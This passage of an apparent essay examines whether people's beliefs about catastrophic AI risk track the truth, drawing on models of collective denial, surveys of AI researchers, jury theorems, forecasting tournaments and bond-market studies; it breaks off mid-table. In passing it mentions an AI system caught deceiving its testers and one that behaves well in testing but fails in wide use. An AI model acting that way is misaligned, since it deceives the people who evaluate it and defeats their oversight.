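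Suppose bad news arrives, and her colleagues accept it and stop working. If she stops too, she gains and loses nothing. If she ignores the news, she spends $10 on effort and later loses $20 through her own work. In the meantime she expects to gain $100, and that hope is worth $25 to her. She ends up $5 worse off than if she had accepted the news.

Now suppose her colleagues ignore the news and carry on. Their work will cost her $80 whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also suffers $20 worth of dread, for a total loss of $100. If she ignores it, she later loses the full $100 and spends $10 on effort, but she can still hope. Because she knows she tends to ignore bad news, she is only 80% sure the news was good. She therefore expects to gain $60 on average, which gives her $15 worth of hope and reduces her total loss to $95.

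| Her colleagues | If she accepts the news | If she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the news | $0 | −$5 |
| Ignore the news | −$100 | −$95 |

She does best by doing what her colleagues do, so realistic groups and groups in denial both stay as they are, even though everyone in a group in denial loses $95. Her colleagues' denial leads her to deny the truth too because it makes the truth more painful to face, not because they might know more, since they all saw the same news. Bénabou calls this the principle of "Mutually Assured Delusion".

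When one person's denial of bad news benefits other people, they become less likely to deny it themselves. Bénabou gives the example of a bank whose employees issue ordinary mortgages during a mild recession. The loans still make money, though less than before, so an employee gains when her overoptimistic colleagues keep working. Their optimism makes the recession less harmful to her, so she has less reason to deny it.

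In the model, beliefs also spread mainly from the top down. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores warnings, while a worker who puts in too much effort does the manager little harm. Workers therefore have more reason to share the manager's illusions than the manager has to share theirs.

### Which kind of group is an AI company?

With respect to catastrophic risk, an AI company resembles the kind of group in which denial spreads. If the technology is dangerous, colleagues who press ahead make a worker more likely to die, and she can't escape that risk by resigning. Bénabou expects collective delusion to be most common in enterprises that use new and complex technology, usually make a profit and carry a small chance of disaster, especially if the people involved have few ways out.

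The same company may be more like the bank with safe mortgages when it faces ordinary business setbacks. If a product sells worse than hoped, a worker may benefit from colleagues who stay cheerful and keep improving it. Bénabou points out that this "can-do" optimism can be valuable in starting a business but dangerous once the organisation takes on higher-stakes ventures.

In the model, a worse possible disaster has two opposite effects on a person's self-deception. It makes her own mistake more harmful to her, which encourages realism, but it also makes her colleagues' denial more frightening, which encourages denial. The second effect can be stronger when her fate depends mostly on what other people do. An AI worker's survival depends almost entirely on other people, so stronger evidence of danger could drive some companies further into denial.

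But this reasoning applies to everyone, because nobody could escape human extinction. Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that could produce collective denial. Yet most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, so fear of a shared disaster does not always lead to denial. Unlike most of the public, AI workers also have careers, skills and reputations tied to the technology.

The model also assumes that everyone recognises bad news, but in AI people disagree about what counts as bad news. When a company catches its system deceiving testers, one employee may see a warning and another may see proof that the tests work. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. His evidence about organisations came from case studies such as Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees held an average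 of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, although they could have sold at nearly any point.

### Did Wall Street believe in the housing boom?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. The people who did this may have known that house prices would crash and carried on for their bonuses, or they may have believed the boom would last. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tried to find out which by looking at how these people handled their own homes, since a bonus can reward someone for selling bad mortgages but not for losing money on a house.

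The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their property deals in public records. For comparison, they also traced the deals of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The table shows how many second homes or more expensive replacement homes each group bought per 100 homeowners.

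| Group | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Stock analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more homes than the analysts or the lawyers, whereas people who foresaw a crash should have bought fewer. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found a clear difference from the analysts in 2005, but not from the lawyers. The managers were also no quicker to sell before prices fell, and their property deals over the whole decade did worse than those of either group.

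The managers' incomes had risen quickly, which may explain some of the purchases. But in 2007–2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, so they had probably expected the good years to last. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks. The researchers also accept that even a perfectly rational person with the managers' information might have missed the bubble.

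The results suggest that most of the managers were sincerely wrong. This is awkward for Caplan's theory, because the managers bought despite having good information and a lot of their own money at risk. They may have come to believe what their work required them to say, or people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that career. The study can't separate these explanations.

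An AI worker's private decisions would be weaker evidence of her beliefs than a homeowner's, because selling a house protects its owner from a fall in house prices, but selling something can't protect anyone from extinction.

### Wishful thinking under threat

Laboratory experiments can test whether a threat distorts beliefs without the influence of career choice or colleagues. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants earned money for accuracy and their answers didn't affect the shock, so they had good reason to report what they saw. Later experiments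 used different visual tasks and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. They tended to see what they hoped to see, especially when the pattern was hard to read. This tendency was fairly stable within individuals but varied between them, and some people leaned towards pessimism instead.

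Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether higher pay for accuracy would reduce wishful thinking. They raised the bonus for a correct answer from €1 to €20 in the first experiment and from 5 pence to £10 in the third. The higher bonuses did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count the dots. Higher pay reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate.

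The larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only in the experiments where extra effort could make the evidence clearer, so people do not always give up a pleasant error when it becomes more expensive. An AI worker can learn a lot about how a current system behaves by studying it, but this may not settle whether people could control a far more capable one. The head of an AI company has much more to lose than an ordinary employee, but these experiments suggest that this alone may not make the head's judgement about control any less wishful. However, £10 is a small sum to lose, and people may think differently about a danger they can do something to prevent.

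In the fifth experiment, people engaged in wishful thinking when they might lose money but were slightly pessimistic when they might win some. If this applies outside the laboratory, an employee afraid of losing her career is more likely to deceive herself than a shareholder hoping for a profit. The size of the possible loss made no clear difference to the bias, so people with the most money at stake may not be the most biased.

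### What do AI workers and investors think?

Few surveys include enough employees of the leading AI companies to compare them with other experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international study of expert opinion, included 272 experts, only nine of whom worked for such a company. Field's survey allows a rough comparison between industry and academia. The table shows respondents' average ratings of each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

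| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If working in industry led people to dismiss the risk, industry respondents should have been the most dismissive on every statement. They were on the first two, but they were slightly less confident than academics in the off switch and were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Many of them may also have worked for companies that only use AI, where nobody's job depends on building more powerful systems.

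Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, studied people more like those in the post's example. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since only five did not, at least six of the 11 company researchers must have named it.

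A career in AI evidently doesn't prevent people from seeing danger in it. But the researchers invited 182 people, and those who agreed to an interview may have been unusually worried, since employees who find the subject silly would have had little reason to spend an hour on it. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and professional contacts, some from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

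Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. Company researchers may know more, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. They may also enjoy thinking that their work will transform the world, and investors may reward them for saying so. But saying that AI will soon become enormously powerful also makes it sound more dangerous, so a financial interest in AI can push people towards either alarm or reassurance.

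Resignations could also change the average view inside a company without changing anyone's mind. If 30 of 100 employees are worried about catastrophe and half of them leave, the share of worried employees falls from 30% to about 18%. Someone who surveyed the remaining staff might then mistakenly conclude that working there makes people complacent.

Investors' beliefs have received even less study. Investors have a financial reason to judge an AI company's profits accurately, but not to judge the risk of extinction accurately, since no investment would be worth anything to them afterwards. Their demands can still influence what companies do. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which means showing investors growing revenue. That pressure can lead a company to release a system quickly even if its staff judge the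 danger accurately.

Anthropic, one of these companies, listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. No study seems to have examined yet how the listing has affected its employees' views. Under Bénabou's model, it could have two opposite effects. Owning shares ties an employee's wealth to her colleagues' decisions, which makes bad news about the company harder to accept. But once she is free to sell her shares, she can avoid losses by selling, which might help her think clearly about the company's finances. Selling would not protect her from a catastrophe, however.

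### Why do company leaders warn about the risk?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as Kestin and Soares note, and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. This is evidence against the view that money makes people dismiss AI risk, because company heads would then be the least likely to mention it.

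People at AI companies who warn about AI risk may believe what they say. A person who thinks someone will build powerful AI anyway could sincerely want a careful company to build it first. But warnings can also benefit the company. They make its products sound powerful, help it recruit people who care about safety, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. If something goes wrong, the company can say it warned everyone.

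Leaders can sign a statement without giving anything up, so a signature doesn't show which of these motives they have. Better evidence would be a leader accepting a rule that hurt their own company more than its rivals, or saying the same thing in private messages as in public. Even then, the leader might be biased about their own company's effect on the risk. A leader who believes "AI is dangerous, but it is safer in our hands" can admit the risk and keep building. Researchers would miss this bias if they asked only how large the risk is. They would also need to ask whether the respondent's own company makes it larger or smaller.

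The LessWrong post suggests a harsher possibility, that some leaders see the danger and accept it for their own gain. Suppose a leader's decision would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the leader values their own life at $10 million, the added risk of losing it costs them $100,000. The $10 million figure suits only small risks, and a rich person would probably demand far more, but even a hundred times $100,000 is only $10 million. A leader who expected to make a billion dollars and cared about nobody else would go ahead even if they judged the risk correctly.

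### Do safety researchers and campaigners have similar biases?

A safety researcher's salary, friends and sense of purpose may depend on the danger being real. If AI turned out to be easy to control, her career would suffer even though humanity would benefit. A high estimate of the risk can also bring a campaigner donations and attention.

The AI worker's calculation also applies to someone who campaigns for a ban on AI. Suppose the risk is negligible, and the campaigner raises the chance of a ban by 0.001 percentage points. If the ban would cause ten million deaths by delaying medical advances, the expected harm is 100 deaths, and the campaigner bears almost none of that harm. A selfish campaigner would have as little reason to check the arguments as a selfish AI worker.

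Safety researchers tend to agree with each other, as they did about the off switch in Field's survey. They may agree because they know the subject best, because only worried people choose such work, or because their colleagues expect them to. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

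There are some signs of social pressure. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett writes that some effective altruists now treat slowing AI down as central to their identity. He says that a prominent member of the movement publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup. This is one person's account of his own quarrel, and it doesn't establish how often such things happen. But it shows how someone could lose friends by disagreeing, the kind of penalty that Kahan thought kept people's climate opinions in line with their group's.

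The signals can also be subtler. When LessWrong redesigned its homepage around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Neyman wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* that he was glad for people to read the book but thought the design looked like an endorsement of its message. A newcomer could easily learn from such a page which view the community respects. But Neyman felt free to complain in public, which is harder in a group that punishes dissent.

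Funding could influence research in the same way. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing AI risk, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey that produced the well-known 5% estimate of extinction risk. Scientific American criticised the survey in an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance, to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, so most were evidently not campaigners.

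A different question can make researchers look much calmer. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threats were not a major concern. Both results can be true, because a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. A group that wants to raise or lower the alarm can do so by choosing which question to ask, even if everyone answers honestly.

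In Bénabou's model, people like hope and dislike dread, so they ignore bad news but never invent it. Fear of dying should therefore tempt safety researchers, like everyone else, to play down the risk. To explain why they might exaggerate it, we have to add the rewards of status, funding and belonging, or a wish to prepare for the worst and avoid disappointment. Since these motives can bias estimates in opposite directions, knowing that someone works on AI safety doesn't tell us whether their estimate is too high or too low.

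A listener can learn more from people who say something their position discourages. Suppose that 30% of an AI company's staff would express concern if the risk were high and 10% would if it were low, while at a safety organisation 95% and 85% of researchers would. A listener who starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high should raise it to 25% after hearing a randomly chosen company employee express concern, but only to 11% after hearing a randomly chosen safety researcher do so. If the person expresses no concern, the listener should lower the estimate to 3.6% for a safety researcher but only to 8% for a company employee. These percentages are invented, and they would change if worried employees had already left or if the company gained from sounding worried.

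## Can public opinion as a whole be accurate when individuals are not?

A crowd can be more accurate than its members. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their average may be close to the truth. Public opinion about AI risk could therefore follow the risk closely even if hardly anyone's own beliefs do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic version of this idea in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If each member has the same chance of picking the better option, that chance is above 50%, and members make their mistakes independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

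If each person is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 people is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. By the same theorem, if each person is right only 49% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 2% of the time.

A related argument suggests that widespread ignorance does little damage. Suppose that 990,000 of a million voters choose at random and the other 10,000 know which option is better. The random votes split almost evenly, usually with a gap of no more than one or two thousand votes, so the informed 1% decide the result. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation.

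### How little each voter needs to know

Downs's reasoning seems to undermine the jury theorem. A larger group combines more votes, but each member has less reason to learn anything, so each vote comes closer to a coin toss. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003; journal version 2006), the economist César Martinelli worked out which effect is stronger.

In his model, a voter who learns nothing has a 50% chance of being right, and she can raise that chance by putting effort into learning. Extra accuracy benefits her only if her vote decides the election, so she keeps learning until the effort of learning a little more would match the expected benefit. That benefit is the increase in her accuracy, multiplied by how much the better outcome is worth to her and by her chance of deciding the election. In a large electorate that chance is tiny but never zero.

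The result depends on what the first bit of information costs. If the cost per unit of accuracy starts at zero and rises from there, every voter learns something, however large the electorate. If it starts above zero, nobody learns anything once the electorate is large enough, and the election is no better than a coin toss. For the trade voter, with her one-in-a-million chance of saving $1,000, an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth a thousandth of a cent, so she will seek it only if it costs her almost nothing.

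The cost of accuracy must also rise slowly at first. Martinelli gives two examples in which the better outcome is worth 1 to each voter and a voter can raise her chance of being right from one half to one half plus *x*. This costs her *x*³ in one example and *x*² in the other, which is more for the same small improvement. The table shows the results.

| Cost of accuracy | Voters | Chance that one voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
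|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ | 101 | 58.2% | 95.3% |
| *x*³ | 1,001 | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| *x*² | 101 | 53.2% | 74.2% |
| *x*² | 1,001 | 51.0% | 74.2% |

With the lower cost, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, even though each voter ends up learning almost nothing. With the higher cost, the gain from adding voters balances the loss from each voter knowing less, and the majority's chance of being right stays at about 74% however many people vote. In both examples, a person who had to decide alone would learn everything and always be right. A crowd can therefore be well informed as a whole and still do worse than one person who knows that the decision is hers.

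Martinelli shows that if voters receive even a little information without trying, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. Information about AI may well meet this condition, because people hear about AI without seeking it out. This is a serious reply to the claim that rational ignorance makes the public unreliable, since the majority could be right even if each person knows little.

But the reply addresses only ignorance, because Martinelli assumes that voters, apart from a minority of committed partisans, get no comfort or approval from either option and so have no motive to resist what they learn. If one side has more partisans, some of the other voters in the model offset the excess by voting the opposite way without learning anything. Few real voters are likely to make that calculation. Martinelli also warns that the analysis would change if voters shared sources or talked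 to each other before the election.

### What shared errors do to an average

The level of AI risk is a quantity, so the natural way to combine beliefs about it is to average them. Suppose that 1,000 people each hold a belief that has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. As in the earlier model, the correlation is across the levels of risk that the world might have had. Measured in units that give the truth and each belief a variance of 1, each person's belief is

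belief = 0.1 × truth + error.

The true risk accounts for 0.1², or 1%, of the variance in one person's belief, and error accounts for the other 99%.

Averaging leaves the first part unchanged, because it is the same for everyone. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the variance of their average is only 0.99/1,000 = 0.00099. The correlation between the average belief and the truth is then

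0.1/√(0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, perhaps because many of them watch the same programmes. The shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. The variance of the average error is 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) ≈ 0.199, and the correlation with the truth falls to

0.1/√(0.01 + 0.199) ≈ 0.22.

Asking more people would hardly help, because even the average of 8 billion beliefs would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the true risk. The next table shows how quickly a crowd loses its advantage.

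| Correlation between two people's errors | Correlation of the average belief with the truth | Number of independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two people's errors would be almost impossible to notice, yet it would make the average of 1,000 people's estimates no more accurate than the average of 91 independent estimates.

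Similar beliefs make public opinion less accurate only when the similarity comes from shared errors. If everyone reads the same accurate report, their beliefs will resemble each other because they are closer to the truth. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the public is accurate or shares an error.

### Do the public's errors lean one way?

Caplan's reply to the miracle of aggregation is that voters' errors are systematic. Suppose the 990,000 uninformed voters in the earlier example lean towards the worse option by just 51% to 49%. This gives it a lead of 19,800 votes, which the 10,000 informed voters can't overcome.

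His evidence is the 1996 survey that compared the public with economists. On one question, 74% of the public but 11% of the economists blamed high petrol prices on greedy oil companies. If the economists are right, the public's errors on this question are far from cancelling out.

But the economists might be the biased ones, since they earn more than most people and critics accuse them of leaning to the right. Caplan tests both explanations. If wealth explained economists' views, rich people who aren't economists should share them, and if conservatism did, conservatives in general should. For the most part they don't, and the gap between economists and the public remains after he adjusts for both.

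Adjusting for income and ideology rules out some biases but not all. Economists read the same textbooks, learn from each other and need each other's approval to publish, so their errors can also correlate. The adjustment can't detect a mistake that comes from their training, because training is what separates economists from everyone else.

The objection is stronger for AI, where experts disagree and have recently made similar errors. In the 2022 risk tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on four measures of progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. A gap between the public and the experts on AI risk could therefore come from errors on either side.

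### Where shared errors about AI could come from

Nobody can measure how strongly people's errors about extinction risk correlate, because that would require knowing the true risk. Researchers can still examine which sources reach many people at once, and whether anything independent of those sources would correct any errors they spread.

News media reach the most people. Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was widely covered, which suggests a common cause, though that cause may have been real evidence. If journalists exaggerated the danger or missed it, millions of people made the same mistake.

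Films about machines that turn on their makers are another common source, and they could distort beliefs in either direction, because they make the danger vivid but also make it look like fiction. They may also give worried and unworried people the same wrong idea of a catastrophe, for example that it would start with robots that hate people, and averaging people's beliefs can't remove an error they share.

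Company messaging may matter more than the size of its audience suggests, because the firms that build the most advanced AI systems also produce much of the evidence about how those systems behave. If they leave something out, even by honest oversight, they can mislead journalists, academics and officials at the same time, including the people who would normally correct the public's mistakes.

A few influential writers play a similar role among people who follow the subject closely. Many of the arguments for AI risk go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others, and many of the popular replies come from a few prominent sceptics. If five friends are worried because they all read the same book, a listener has heard only one argument from them, and a flaw in the book would affect all five friends' views.

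The social pressures that *AI risk and the rational voter* describes can also produce shared errors. What counts as weird depends on what most people already think, so everyone who wants to fit in moves in the same direction. People who want to stand out offset this only partly.

Party loyalty may distort the average belief less than it distorts individual beliefs. When Republicans became less concerned about AI and Democrats more concerned, Pew's overall figure hardly changed. Errors tend to cancel when they push two equally large groups in opposite directions, but not when both parties make the same mistake.

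### How much did averaging help forecasters?

The risk tournament offers a direct test of averaging. The Forecasting Research Institute took the median forecast on each of the 38 short-term questions that now have answers. These medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, the medians beat about 84% of participants.

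Taking the median forecast also helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the improvement from taking the median.

These questions were about things like the price of hydrogen and AI test scores, and none was about extinction. Averaging improves forecasts when people make different mistakes, but most participants made the same mistake about AI progress, so the median was wrong too. If forecasters share a mistaken assumption about whether people can control advanced AI, a median forecast for 2100 will reflect it too.

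### What could interest rates reveal?

Investors in financial markets, unlike voters, have a selfish reason to be right, because an investor who sees what others have missed can profit without persuading anyone. Confident, well-informed investors can also bet more, which gives their views more weight in the price.

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using this crowd to judge the prospects for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They argued that if investors expected it soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high, whether investors expected AI to bring enormous wealth or human extinction.

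Someone who expects to be rich in 20 years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula combines the two effects:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the economic growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not be alive to see it, and *σ* measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

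Actual rates were far lower than that. The 30-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make money by betting on higher rates.

Rates have since risen, and in August 2026 the 30-year real rate was above 3%, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). But the rise may have causes unrelated to transformative AI. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) linked it to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI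 is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI is the cause and blames government deficits instead. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026), he notes that long-term rates barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in November. Because so many things influence interest rates, their level alone can't show what investors think of AI.

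### Bond prices around AI releases

Changes in interest rates just after news about AI should be easier to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They compared changes in US government bond yields (the returns that buyers receive) around those dates with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

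Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The drop was clearest within 15 trading days of a release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. There was no clear change around the other 13.

So investors do seem to respond to news about AI, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory would suggest. For a simple version of that theory to explain their response, each release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lower the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points.

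Under the second explanation, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. They would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% and then become much calmer as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

One is that AI makes shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds fall behind. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

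Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue grows with the economy and most spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. However, if investors had come to see the debt as safer around the releases, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found that it hardly changed.

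A fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect either less or more from AI, depending on the economic model. The direction yields move may also depend on the type of AI release. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

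### Why prices may reveal little about extinction

Even a perfectly efficient market might reveal little about extinction risk, partly because the expected effect on interest rates is so small. In the formula, each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, so it would add only 0.05 points. The yield on 10-year US government bonds fell by more than that, 0.09 points, on 15 October 2026 alone (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Only a large and imminent risk would stand out, such as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which would add about one point.

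Investors also can't collect on a correct prediction of extinction. A person who foresees it can borrow money and spend it beforehand, but she profits only if other investors become frightened first and push interest rates up. She could therefore be right about the danger and still lose her bet if others don't come to share her belief.

Comparing the prices of two bonds doesn't reveal investors' fear of extinction either. Suppose two bonds that pay out in 2046 cost $80 and $60. If investors come to think there is a 10% chance of extinction before then, and nothing else changes, the prices fall to $72 and $54. The first bond still costs a third more than the second, so the price ratio stays the same. Andrews and Farboodi used this fact to show that changing beliefs about extreme outcomes can't fully explain their results, because the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds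 changed around the releases.

Share prices are no better as a measure of AI risk. Chow and colleagues note that a high price for Alphabet or a chipmaker can reflect hopes that AI will go well, but can't show how likely investors think AI is to go badly.

There is some evidence that people save less and get less education when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found almost no research on whether interest rates respond to a danger to all of humanity.

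Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors could lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear hard times, whereas fear of extinction would raise them. Catastrophic AI risk includes both kinds of outcome, so if investors feared them equally, the two effects might cancel out and leave rates unchanged.

### Would people respond once the danger became visible?

Public opinion doesn't have to follow the risk closely today, as long as it does before it is too late. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. He calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

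Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" can be true even if everyone expects people to act, but people often shorten it to "there will be a disaster". That frightening prediction can then turn out false because it prompts people to prevent the disaster.

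If the bias is common, the comparison with voters may exaggerate the danger of public indifference. But Schubert does not claim that people always act in time, and commenters on his post offered counterexamples, such as the crisis that led to the First World War, which lasted more than a month without diplomats managing to prevent the war. Another commenter pointed out that testing whether the bias exists would require a representative sample of predictions, not a list of memorable ones. A list of averted disasters is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a failure to prevent human extinction.

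The year 2000 computer problem also differs from AI risk in that a company could protect itself by repairing its own computers, whatever other companies did. It therefore had a selfish reason to understand the problem. A person who takes AI risk seriously gets no such protection. If the danger became visible, everyone would learn more about it without effort, but an ordinary citizen would have no more influence over it.

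Schubert lists conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely, and several may apply to AI. One is that the danger is hard to observe, and he gives advanced AI as a possible example. A system could behave well in testing, so that the problem goes unnoticed until it is in wide use. Another is that more immediate concerns take attention away from the danger. Most American voters who think extinction likely still rank other issues higher. A third is conflict between the parties who would have to cooperate. Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would take the lead.

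There are also signs that people are already responding to the risk. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, before any catastrophe had occurred. Someone who expected humanity to ignore the risk would have predicted less of a response, although the call does not guarantee a slowdown.

Whether people would have enough time to learn about AI risk depends mostly on how AI failures unfold. If systems improve gradually and cause smaller disasters first, people could learn from those, as Yann LeCun expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considers smaller disasters much more likely than a catastrophe, but its forecasts don't show which would come first. A catastrophe might happen precisely when there was no earlier warning.

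Speed is also a problem, because people need time to agree on what a warning means and then to act on it. Even AI researchers have underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a government that relied on their forecasts could have far less time to respond than it expected.

Schubert adds that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. If people feel sure that others will deal with the danger once it becomes visible, fewer of them will do the work needed to make the prediction come true.

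## What would make people's beliefs about AI risk more accurate?

In the earlier model, a person's belief follows the truth more closely when she has more to lose from being wrong, when information is easier for her to get, or when she feels less drawn to a position for reasons other than the evidence. She has more to lose from being wrong when her own judgement is more likely to decide what happens. Governments, companies and researchers can influence all of these factors, but they have tested few of the possible remedies on beliefs about AI.

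### Larger payments for correct answers

Small payments brought American partisans' answers closer together without making them much more accurate. Perhaps a dollar was too little. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. Some students could earn about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

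The questions were ones people often get wrong. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a far higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Another task was to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that everyone drinking alcohol in a bar must be old enough. Other questions were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10.

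Students who could earn $130 took about 40% longer to answer. The table shows roughly how often they were right.

| Task | Correct, $1.30 | Correct, $130 |
|---|---|---|
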